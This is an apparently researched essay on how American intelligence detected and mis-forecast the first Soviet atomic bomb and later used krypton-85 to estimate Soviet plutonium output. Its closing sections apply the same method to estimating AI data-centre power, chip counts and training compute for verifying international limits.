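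Maurice Shapiro, who worked on cosmic rays at the same laboratory, then used thick photographic emulsion to record the tracks of the alpha particles. The length of a track depends on the particle's energy, and plutonium's alpha particles have more energy than uranium's. The track lengths were consistent with plutonium. This measurement alone was not conclusive, because polonium, which rain also collects, emits alpha particles of nearly the same energy, so the identification relied on the chemists having removed the polonium first.

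Finding plutonium did not quite prove that the core was made of it. A uranium-235 bomb with a natural uranium tamper would also leave some, though much less, because neptunium-239 decays into plutonium-239. RDS-1 held 6.4 kilograms of plutonium, and a 22-kiloton explosion splits only about 1.25 kilograms of material, which left about 5 kilograms of plutonium to scatter. Chemists could tell which kind of bomb had exploded by comparing the amounts of plutonium and fission products in the same water.

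Los Alamos purified the Navy's sample, and a plutonium chemist at a University of California laboratory measured its isotopes. Northrup and Rock report that the mixture of isotopes indicated a nuclear explosion rather than a reactor accident. They do not explain why, but a bomb's fast neutrons turn some of its plutonium into other isotopes in different proportions than a reactor's slow neutrons do.

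The plutonium finding remained Top Secret for more than twelve years, although it nearly became public within weeks. On 28 October 1949, in a speech at a banquet for a symposium on Geiger counters, Sumner Pike of the Atomic Energy Commission casually mentioned that the Soviet bomb had used plutonium. Reporters were present, but Friedman and colleagues say that nobody without prior knowledge seemed to notice.

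The Soviets had spied on a massive scale, but the debris was weak evidence of it. Invention & Technology argues that the bomb's similarity to the American one showed the extent of the spying. However, the debris revealed which materials were in the bomb, not how the designers had arranged them. A plutonium core inside a uranium tamper was a natural choice for any country with a plutonium reactor, and the US government had described the purpose of a tamper in its official account in 1945.

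### How far the laboratories agreed

Four groups of scientists examined the debris. The table uses Burr's summaries of their reports and the Navy scientists' own account. A dash means the summary gives no date for the explosion.

| Laboratory | Material | Date of the fission | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracerlab, through AFOAT-1 | Filter papers from American aircraft | 27 to 30 August | 19 September |
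| Naval Research Laboratory | Rainwater from Kodiak and Washington | Probably not before 24 August | 22 September |
| British laboratories | Samples from British flights | – | 22 September |
| Los Alamos | Debris supplied by AFOAT-1 | Probably within the past month | 4 October |

The groups agreed that the debris contained recent fission products, and their dates are compatible, though the Navy and Los Alamos results were much less precise than Tracerlab's. The Navy gave only an earliest possible date, but the aircraft had caught the first debris on 3 September, so the explosion must have happened in the ten days before that. Los Alamos must have counted its month from when it analysed the samples, because a month counted back from its report would start on 4 September, after the aircraft had found the cloud.

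According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab placed the explosion at midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, only an hour before it happened. To justify such precision, the chemists would have needed to know the molybdenum ratio to within about 1 per cent. That midnight is also the midpoint of the four days from 27 to 30 August. Tracerlab's figure was therefore probably the middle of a range, with an uncertainty of up to two days either way, and its closeness to the true time was partly luck.

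The Navy's result was the most independent of the three American ones. Navy chemists had collected their own samples by a different method and used their own instruments. The Navy also passed information to AFOAT-1 and seldom received any in return, which frustrated its scientists but made it less likely that Tracerlab's answer had influenced theirs.

Los Alamos provided a weaker check on Tracerlab's results than the British did. AFOAT-1 supplied its sample, and Roderick Spence, who led the analysis there, had helped Tracerlab improve its methods. Tracerlab had also calibrated its work on Los Alamos material, so a mistake in the reference samples could have misled both laboratories. The British had their own samples and chemists, though they knew what the Americans suspected. A shared error in half-lives or yields might have shifted everyone's estimated date for the explosion by a few days,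 but it could not have made natural radioactivity look like barium-140.

### From the laboratories to the president

On 9 September, Hillenkoetter reported to Truman that there had been "no confirmation of any man-made atomic explosion at this time", according to the text reproduced by Atomic Archive. This caution was reasonable, since Tracerlab had had its first sample for only about three days. He restricted the report to very few readers and asked them to treat it carefully. American intelligence confirmed the test to Truman on 21 September, according to Lynch, while Invention & Technology says that he heard on the 20th.

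Truman and others were reluctant to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. The Air Force asked Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime scientific research, to chair a panel to review the evidence. Its members included Oppenheimer, who had called the detection programme "nonsense" eighteen months earlier. Zumwalt and Henriques presented Tracerlab's results, and the panel also heard from Los Alamos, the Navy and the British. Three of these groups had not yet finished their written reports, so the panel must have relied partly on preliminary findings.

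The panel wrote to Vandenberg on 20 September. By Northrup and Rock's account, it concluded that an atomic bomb had been detonated, and found the evidence consistent with a bomb similar in nuclear composition to the one the United States had tested at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945. It had considered other explanations and thought none technically likely. The alternative that best fitted the data would itself have required enough plutonium to make a bomb. So even if the panel was wrong about the explosion, the Soviets had the plutonium at least a year earlier than American estimates had expected.

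Some officials began preparing for a public announcement without waiting for the panel. On the afternoon of 19 September, George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, told colleagues that the government had learned of an atomic explosion in Russia and that the president would soon announce it. According to a State Department memorandum by Carlton Savage, one of those colleagues, the group worked at Kennan's house until eleven that night on answers to questions the announcement might raise, and checked the text with the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

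Vandenberg passed the panel's letter and AFOAT-1's technical report to the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, on about 21 or 22 September. In his covering memorandum, *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (U.S. Air Force, 1949), he wrote that he believed an atomic bomb had been detonated "over the Asiatic land mass" (quoted in Burr) between 26 and 29 August.

By then the argument was about whether to tell the public. On the 21st Savage learned that Truman was not ready to make the announcement. Charles Ross, the White House press secretary, told him that Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign minister, Ernest Bevin, both advised against it for the moment. They thought a presidential statement would overdramatize the situation. Americans, already facing possible strikes, had had about all the bad news they could stand.

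Northrup and Rock describe a final meeting on 23 September in the office of Stephen Early, whom they call the president's secretary. Someone recommended waiting a few days for a more complete chemical analysis. Before Early could act on this, he took a telephone call, then said that the statement had to go out at once because a rumour of the test would be public within an hour.

Some details of this story may be wrong. Northrup and Rock published it seventeen years later, and Ross, not Early, was the president's press secretary in 1949. Savage recorded that the State Department heard at nine that morning that the announcement would come at eleven, two hours later, not one. The rumour may well have settled the timing, but the text was ready by then. Burr gives another reason, that the White House wanted to speak before the Kremlin could boast of its success.

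In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman said the government had evidence of a recent "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union. The Bush panel had called it a bomb, which Truman did not, but he was more specific about the location than Vandenberg, who had written only of Asia. To reassure, Truman added that the government had always taken such a development into account, and he quoted his own remark of nearly four years earlier that foreign research could catch up in time. In a statement the same day, Acheson said the event did not change American policy.

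London and Ottawa made announcements at the same time as Truman. A newspaper report, *RUSSIANS HAVE BOMB*, quoted the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as saying that if there had been an atomic explosion in Russia, a bomb had caused it. Truman gave neither the estimated date of the test nor the method of detection. According to Burr, the Soviets nevertheless learned from spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected it.

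### What the debris could not show

Analysts could not tell from the debris whether the Soviets had more bombs, because the debris from this one would have been the same either way. Analysts can estimate how much plutonium a bomb contained from the fraction that split and the yield of the explosion. In September 1949 they had no reliable figure for the yield, and even the exact weight of the charge would not have told them how much plutonium the Soviets had left. By the end of that year the Soviet reactor had made about 35 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five such charges.

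The chemists could not tell from the debris how much the device weighed or whether an aircraft could carry it. The debris also did not show how many reactors the Soviets were running or how fast they could make more plutonium. To estimate Soviet production, the Americans later had to measure the krypton-85 that the plutonium plants released.

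## Why the forecasts were late, and what changed afterwards

On 17 October 1949, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, Hillenkoetter had to explain the CIA's forecasts to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the secret transcript, which Burr quotes, he said that "our estimate was not too far off" because the error was only "a few months". He added, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was counting from mid-1950, the CIA's earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, then read out the 1949 estimates, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Milliken called this a "very bad mis-estimate" and doubted that the country had an adequate intelligence organisation or would soon get one. Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia "like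 you order groceries in the morning".

Hillenkoetter admitted to an error of ten months, measured from the earliest possible date of mid-1950. In one way, this was worse than the error in the most probable date. A most probable date can be wrong even when analysts have judged the evidence well, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But the earliest possible date was supposed to be a limit, so a bomb before mid-1950 meant the analysts had ruled out something that was possible.

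The wrong starting date for the first Soviet reactor accounts for about ten months of the error, and the assumption that the Soviets would work slowly accounts for the other three years. Many explanations of the failure cover only one of these mistakes.

### Explanations that gave Soviet science no credit

Senator Edwin Johnson doubted at the hearing that the Soviets could have found "the very best way to do this job" on their own. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was highly proficient. He also warned the committee against assuming that Russian scientists "are dumb or something", according to Houghton, but neither he nor the committee pursued the point.

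Houghton finds six other explanations in the hearing and in public debate over the following years:

- The Smyth report of 1945 had told the Soviets how to make a bomb.
- They had started before 1945.
- They had stolen the secret.
- They had found uranium in places the Americans had not surveyed, or had got it from the United States.
- They had saved time by ignoring their workers' safety.
- Captured German scientists had done the hard part.

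He argues that these explanations let Americans go on thinking of the Soviet Union as backward, but most of them were partly true. The Soviets did start in 1943, though on a tiny scale, and they did have spies, foreign uranium and forced labour. German chemists did speed up the production of uranium metal.

The story about American uranium was the weakest. In December 1949 a former Air Force major, George Racy Jordan, told a congressional committee that Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's adviser, had helped send uranium and atomic documents to the Soviet Union during the war. All the uranium shipments reported at the time add up to about 1,400 pounds (630 kilograms), or about 0.3 per cent of the metal the Soviets needed for their first two reactors.

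Vannevar Bush, who chaired the panel that confirmed the Soviet test, had a low opinion of Soviet science. In his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, he argued that a dictatorship like Stalin's could build up masses of war material but was "not adapted for effective performance in pioneering fields". He may have been right about pioneering work, but the first Soviet bomb was a copy of an American one, and making it mostly required concentrating labour and materials on a known task, which Bush thought such governments did well.

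### Why the analysts missed the earliest date

To get the earliest date right, the analysts needed to know that the Soviets had a working reactor by the end of 1946. The simplest explanation for why they didn't know is Soviet secrecy. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell argues that the Soviet Union was an "immensely tough target" and that access to information mattered more than anything the Americans believed about Soviet science. Secrecy is a good explanation for why the analysts missed the reactor, but a weaker excuse for the earliest date they set, because analysts who know they lack information about a country should be slow to call anything there impossible.

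They also knew of the calcium orders from Bitterfeld, which should have made them more careful. Steury suggests that they undervalued this evidence because most were scientists and engineers, used to hard data and perhaps not to the "softer" reports of secret agents. Yet wartime aerial photographs of Bitterfeld supported the agent's account. Interpreters could pick out the calcium plant and check his production figures against it.

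The analysts trusted some secret reports. In June 1947, when they rejected the large programme that the calcium implied, they cited information that Soviet work was going badly. In 1948 they raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves partly because of new reports from the field. They seem to have accepted agents' reports more readily when these matched their existing views or required only small changes to them.

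Steury also thinks ORE may not have paid enough attention to the subject. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with the Berlin blockade, a possible communist victory in the Italian elections, and whether the Soviets meant to attack the West. They correctly judged that an attack was unlikely.

The count of 80 overstates the neglect, because the CIA also reported on the Soviet bomb in separate memoranda and in the joint committee's regular estimates. Specialists worked on the question throughout. The neglect may explain why the rest of ORE did so little to challenge these specialists.

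Burr illustrates ORE's detachment by noting that on 20 September 1949 it repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. But Hillenkoetter had restricted the news of the radioactive cloud, so ORE's writers may not have known about it.

Another possibility is that the Soviets deceived the Americans. The historian Charles Ziegler subtitled his 1997 article on these forecasts *Myths, Monopolies and Maskirovka*. *Maskirovka* is Russian for military deception. The first two words fit the uranium question well, because the West had a near-monopoly of rich ore and the idea that this would keep the Soviets from making a bomb was a myth. The case for deception is much weaker, because the analysts had taken their uranium figures from prewar surveys.

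Soviet concealment did more harm to the American forecasts than any known lie. Anyone who believed Molotov's hint of November 1947 would have expected a bomb too early, and after Truman's announcement the Soviets still tried to give the impression that they had possessed one since 1947. In 1948 the CIA received a report that lack of progress had disturbed the Soviet leadership. Such a story could have been planted to encourage a late forecast, but it may have been true, because the project did miss its deadlines.

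### Espionage and the two dates

According to Steury, ORE did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything from penetrating the Manhattan Project, and the CIA still held this view in an estimate of 10 July 1950. Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviets about five months earlier.

Before Fuchs confessed, the analysts could not have known what he had passed on. But they knew that Soviet agents were after atomic secrets, because Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 and exposed a spy ring that included a British physicist on the atomic project. They could at least have asked how much sooner the Soviets would build a bomb if they had the American design.

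Subtracting the year or two that Burr attributes to espionage moves the earliest date in the official forecasts to between mid-1948 and mid-1949, and the most probable date to between mid-1951 and mid-1952. The earliest date would then have been correct, but the most probable date would still have been two to three years late. Ignoring espionage is therefore enough to explain the error in the earliest date, but only part of the error in the most probable date.

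### Why the most probable date was almost four years late

Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, sent Hillenkoetter a memorandum on 29 September, six days after Truman's announcement. In it, as quoted by Steury, he complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating Soviet progress. He used "conventional intelligence" to mean estimates of Soviet uranium based entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Steury takes this as a criticism of analysis rather than collection, since the CIA had gathered useful information but had not put it together.

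Machle had a stake in the question, because he was responsible for scientific intelligence and the last forecast before the test, the report of 24 August, carried a serial number from the Office of Scientific Intelligence. It was more comfortable for him to blame old surveys than to blame the people who had relied on them.

He was right about the overconfidence in ore figures, which Lowenhaupt later called hubris. The analysts even knew the Soviets were looking for more uranium. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had visited Elektrostal, told them that a former director of the Jáchymov mines was prospecting near Tashkent. But overconfidence about ore does not by itself explain the American forecast of mid-1953, since the British shared it and forecast January 1951.

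A better explanation for the slow pace they forecast is that the forecasters expected the Soviets to meet the delays of an ordinary industrial project. In the army engineers' method that Lowenhaupt described, the minimum time for a job gives the earliest date, and adding the likely delays gives the most probable date. Gordin stresses that the forecasters did not allow for the priority Stalin would give the bomb. Such priority reduces delays. In late 1947, by Bukharin's figures, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site in the Urals and about 10,000 at Sarov.

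The forecasters had given some thought to how much effort the Soviets would make. In 1945 Groves allowed for a crash programme, but his later forecasts assumed slower progress. In 1949 the analysts still put the most likely date three years after the earliest possible one. The Soviets finished close to the earliest date.

### Scattered offices or excluded scientists

Houghton thinks the way the Americans organised atomic intelligence after the war was an important and perhaps decisive reason for the failure. During the war, Groves had put all of it under his own control, and his Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found that Germany was years away from a bomb. Afterwards, the government split this work among several agencies, which guarded their information from one another.

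All three reviewers in the roundtable reject the argument. McDonnell and Nancy Gallagher point out that Alsos succeeded because it could reach German laboratories and question German scientists, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner adds that a central office would have helped only if better estimates had existed and failed to reach senior officials. He reads Houghton's evidence as showing that no better estimates existed.

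The history of the calcium supports Rovner's claim, although the claim is a little too strong because the British forecast was somewhat better. A single report in June 1947 already contained the figures for both ore and calcium, and the analysts compared them and chose the wrong one. It is also unclear who would have run a stronger central office. If Groves had kept the job, he would have brought his view that the Soviets would not have a bomb until 1955 or later.

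Rovner and Gallagher blame the exclusion of outside scientists instead. Many physicists had warned of an early Soviet bomb, but officials distrusted them for also wanting international control of atomic energy. Gallagher goes further and argues that Groves and others who wanted to keep the monopoly deliberately shut these physicists out. The physicists could have pointed out that a second country would avoid many of the first one's mistakes, an argument the official forecasts badly needed.

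The government did consult some scientists, and they were not always right. ORE's own nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer chaired important government committees in these years, did not lose his security clearance until 1954, and in April 1948 expected no Soviet bomb for a long time. These facts count against Gallagher's claim that Groves set out to discredit Oppenheimer and his associates because they knew how quickly the Soviets could succeed. More outside advice might have widened the range of dates under discussion, but it would not necessarily have moved the official estimate to 1949.

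### From underestimates to overestimates

The government began revising its estimates at once. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee wrote *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 October, eight days after the announcement, for the war planners of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four days later, Air Force officers were studying how the Soviets might use atomic weapons. According to Burr, they concluded that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already reach targets in the north-western United States and return, and could hit cities farther east on one-way flights.

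Burr comments that this had little to do with the real situation. The Soviets had just used up the plutonium for their first bomb, and by the end of 1951 they still had only a handful of weapons that aircraft could deliver.

The forecasts of the Soviet stockpile rose even more sharply. In 1948 the CIA had put the most they could have by 1955 at 50 bombs. In April 1950 the authors of NSC 68, a review of American strategy by the State and Defense Departments, used these CIA figures:

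| Date | Soviet bombs, CIA estimate in NSC 68 |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

NSC 68 presents these as estimates of what the Soviets could produce, and the early ones were reasonable by that measure. By Diakov's figures, Soviet reactors had made enough plutonium for about ten bombs by mid-1950 and perhaps 30 to 40 by mid-1951. But some of that plutonium was still inside the reactors or the separation plant, and the Soviets did not produce weapons in quantity until 1953. The estimate for mid-1951 was several times too high as a count of bombs ready for use.

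Before the test, the analysts had allowed for every delay in making plutonium. Afterwards they made the opposite mistake and allowed for hardly any delay in turning it into weapons. The second mistake was safer for war planners but expensive. NSC 68 treated the date when the Soviets would have 200 bombs as critical, which gave the United States about four years to rearm.

### ORE's abolition and AFOAT-1's success

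The CIA abolished ORE in late 1950. Steury writes that the failure to predict the Soviet test was the main specific reason people gave, but the office was in trouble well before August 1949. According to the State Department's history of the period, a survey group under Allen Dulles had already recommended replacing ORE with a small division to combine other agencies' work. Steury writes that the group also criticised a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence.

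The National Security Council received a shorter version of the recommendations on 1 July 1949, the same day as the joint committee's last forecast before the test. The agencies then argued over the recommendations for more than a year. ORE also failed to predict the outbreak of the Korean War. Reform came only after that war had begun and General Walter Bedell Smith had replaced Hillenkoetter in October 1950. The failure to predict the Soviet test made ORE harder to defend, but the campaign against the office had already begun.

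Reorganisation did not quickly improve scientific intelligence. Houghton cites an official survey of the Office of Scientific Intelligence from early 1952, which found "abysmal gaps" in American knowledge of Soviet research and continuing rivalry between the CIA and the armed services.

AFOAT-1, by contrast, had proved its value, and the Air Force got the money for its full network. Bukharin describes debris analysis as the main American method for following Soviet weapons development in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists could work out a bomb's yield, efficiency and materials by comparing its debris with debris from American tests. They detected and correctly described many of the important Soviet designs up to 1962. In 1963 the two countries agreed to test only underground, which kept much of the debris from reaching the air.

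### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

The test also sharpened a debate over the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. At the end of October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission called in its scientific advisers to ask whether it was doing everything it should for the country's defence (General Advisory Committee, 1949). A majority of the advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue it.

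McDonnell argues that the Soviet test was not one of the reasons for this decision. His evidence is a study Truman ordered in July 1949, before the test, on speeding up the atomic programme. In October the study described the acceleration as a continuation of earlier plans and not a "counter-development to the Soviet explosion". But it also said that the explosion made the acceleration more urgent, and its subject was atomic weapons in general. The study is good evidence that the United States would have built more bombs anyway, but weaker evidence about why Truman chose the hydrogen bomb when he did. By McDonnell's own account, Truman gave particular weight to the chance that the Soviets might build one, which was much easier to believe after the August 1949 test.

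Two of the advisers, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested a compromise in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each promise not to test a hydrogen bomb and would check on the other by remote detection, without inspectors. AFOAT-1 had just shown that a test thousands of kilometres away could be detected. Gallagher writes that officials never seriously considered the proposal, though later advisers used the same reasoning in the talks that led to the test ban of 1963.

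She adds that committee members correctly predicted a shorter American lead this time. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a less powerful type of thermonuclear bomb nine months later. They did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, but that three-year gap was still shorter than the gap of just over four years between the first atomic tests.

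NSC 68 had the broader aim of greatly increasing military spending. Burr says the loss of the atomic monopoly was one of several events that prompted it. The effect of NSC 68 is hard to separate from that of the Korean War, which began ten weeks later. Burr also links the war to the Soviet test, arguing that having the bomb made Stalin more confident when he approved the North Korean invasion.

### Measuring plutonium production from krypton-85

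To estimate how many more bombs the Soviets could make, the Americans used krypton-85, a gas trapped in reactor fuel. Separation plants release it when they dissolve the fuel to recover plutonium.

Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, explains why krypton-85 is useful for detecting reprocessing. The gas hardly reacts with anything, so plants have difficulty capturing it. Its half-life is 10.8 years, so it loses only about 6 per cent of its radioactivity each year and builds up in the atmosphere. Iodine-131, another fission product that early investigators looked for, has a half-life of eight days. Filters can hold it back, and rain washes it out of the air.

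The amount of krypton-85 gives the amount of plutonium:

P = (K − W) ÷ g

P is the plutonium that Soviet plants have separated, in kilograms. K is all the krypton-85 that plants around the world have released, in grams. Analysts can find K by measuring the gas in air samples, scaling up to the whole atmosphere and adding back what has decayed. W is the part released by Western plants, and g is the grams of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium.

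In one day, a 100-megawatt reactor splits about 2.7 × 10²³ atoms and, by Diakov's figures, makes about 0.1 kilograms of plutonium. About 0.28 per cent of uranium-235 fissions lead to krypton-85, so the reactor also makes roughly 0.1 grams of that gas a day. This puts g at about 1 gram of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium. Making the plutonium for a bomb like RDS-1 therefore produces about 6 grams of the gas, spread through the Earth's atmosphere.

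Schoeppner dates the Anglo-American effort to 1945–1958. Its first aim was to confirm that a Soviet programme existed, and its second to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets had made. Krypton-85 could hardly have warned of the first test. The Soviet separation plant had started only in December 1948 and could have released perhaps 10 to 20 grams by August 1949. American plants had already released some 300 grams, if most of the roughly 50 bombs the United States had in 1948 used plutonium.

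The subtraction is also the main limit on the method's accuracy. The table shows how the Soviet figure changes if analysts measure the world total 5 per cent too high but know the Western release exactly.

| Western release compared with Soviet release | Error in the Soviet figure |
|---|---|
| 20 times as large | 105% |
| 10 times as large | 55% |
| 3 times as large | 20% |
| Equal | 10% |

The estimates therefore became more reliable as Soviet production grew, but other errors remained. The value of g depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, which the Soviets kept secret, and the estimates leave out plutonium in fuel that has not yet been dissolved.

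The method also cannot detect uranium-235 production, because enrichment plants separate isotopes without splitting atoms and so make no krypton. Bukharin reports that in 1954 American analysts called their ignorance of Soviet enrichment one of the most serious gaps in their intelligence. In 1964 they judged that the Soviets were unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that use far less electricity than the older process. The Soviets had opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had an industrial-scale plant running by 1964.

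Krypton-85 is harder to use today because decades of plutonium separation have raised the background level in the air. Schoeppner calculates that two or three monitoring stations downwind of a known plant, such as the one at Dimona in Israel or Yongbyon in North Korea, could confirm that it had shut down but could not measure its output accurately. To be 90 per cent certain that there was no secret plant operating in an area the size of the United States, inspectors would need about 50 air samples a day from random places, or about 150 if the plant made only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year.

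## Estimating AI development from chips, power and buildings

The Americans could use krypton-85 measurements to estimate how much plutonium Soviet plants had made. AI laboratories release no comparable gas, so outsiders judging a laboratory's progress mostly start with its inputs, as analysts in the 1940s did with uranium and calcium.

The main input to AI development is computation. To train an AI model, developers run it on vast amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers after each step. They do this on specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in data centres. AI compute is the total number of operations the chips perform. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

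### What a data centre looks like from outside

Most large data centres look like windowless warehouses. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) lists the visible differences as electricity substations and either huge cooling towers or rows of dozens of industrial air conditioners. The research group Epoch AI looks for similar features in satellite images. Its *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a factory or a warehouse by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside a building, though the cables still come out of it.

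American companies normally need a local air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when a finished building starts running.

Construction is slow enough to give some warning. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years. Even free, low-resolution satellite images show cleared land and new buildings. The power supply is also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Public satellite images already show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters with similar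 power needs. A developer could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look before it buys an image. After news reports that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's staff searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A developer that kept its plans out of the news would be harder to find this way. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most that will never reach about 100 megawatts, so the missing capacity is not necessarily secret.

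### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch calculates it as follows:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To estimate a cooling unit's capacity from a photograph, Epoch built a model that relates the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to features such as the number and width of their fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of 212 megawatts.

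Some estimates will be less accurate. The product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Where Epoch had other evidence of a site's power, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the power indicated by that evidence. But Epoch had used the same evidence to adjust the model after larger initial errors, so the model may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

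Some larger errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch's staff once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Using several kinds of evidence makes such mistakes easier to catch. For each building at Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

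In November 2026, the largest operating site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was the one Amazon and Anthropic share in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second, with about 946 megawatts. An error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put Colossus 2 between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts, so Epoch cannot be sure which site is larger. Even with this uncertainty, the capacity of each site is comparable to the average power use of the city of San Diego, about 800 megawatts.

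### From megawatts to operations

An outsider who knows a site's power can estimate how much computing it could do:

operations = (power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the work achieves. The table applies the formula to a site that appears to have 100 megawatts of IT power and runs for 90 days.

| Term | Low | Central | High |
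|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71 MW | 100 MW | 140 MW |
| Type of chip | H100 | B200 | B200 |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Number of chips | 47,000 | 48,000 | 67,000 |
| Speed per chip (operations a second) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Running time | 75 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| **Total operations** | **1.2 × 10²⁶** | **6.5 × 10²⁶** | **1.3 × 10²⁷** |

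The range for power uses Epoch's factor of 1.4. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and network. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives the figure for the H100, putting 100,000 of these chips at about 150 megawatts. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, draws about 1.2 kilowatts by itself, and Epoch multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest. The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most leading developers use in training. The utilisation figures are assumptions, and so is the low running time, which allows for breakdowns and a late start.

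The highest total is eleven times the lowest, but reaching either extreme requires every error to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range narrows to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷, a factor of four. The uranium calculation of July 1949 was about as precise, since its highest number of bombs was three times its lowest.

The type of chip matters more than the power estimate. A megawatt of B200s provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents. The figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* work out to about 840 per megawatt for that site's mix of Google chips, and those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* work out to about 480 for a site in Inner Mongolia. Two sites with identical cooling equipment could therefore differ in computing power by a factor of two and a half. When Epoch does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from what the owner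 was buying at the time.

Even a range this wide can be useful. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international limits on AI training. Four of them cap the number of operations, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Even on the lowest assumptions, the 100-megawatt site could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ in 90 days, but an observer couldn't tell from its power whether it could exceed a limit of 10²⁷.

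### Counting chips

Outsiders can also count AI chips without finding the buildings that hold them, because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these 3.4 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

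This is a better starting point than Groves had. His survey could not include ore that nobody had found, such as the deposits in Saxony, whereas chips are manufactured and have no undiscovered deposits. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, allows for the possibility that none did.

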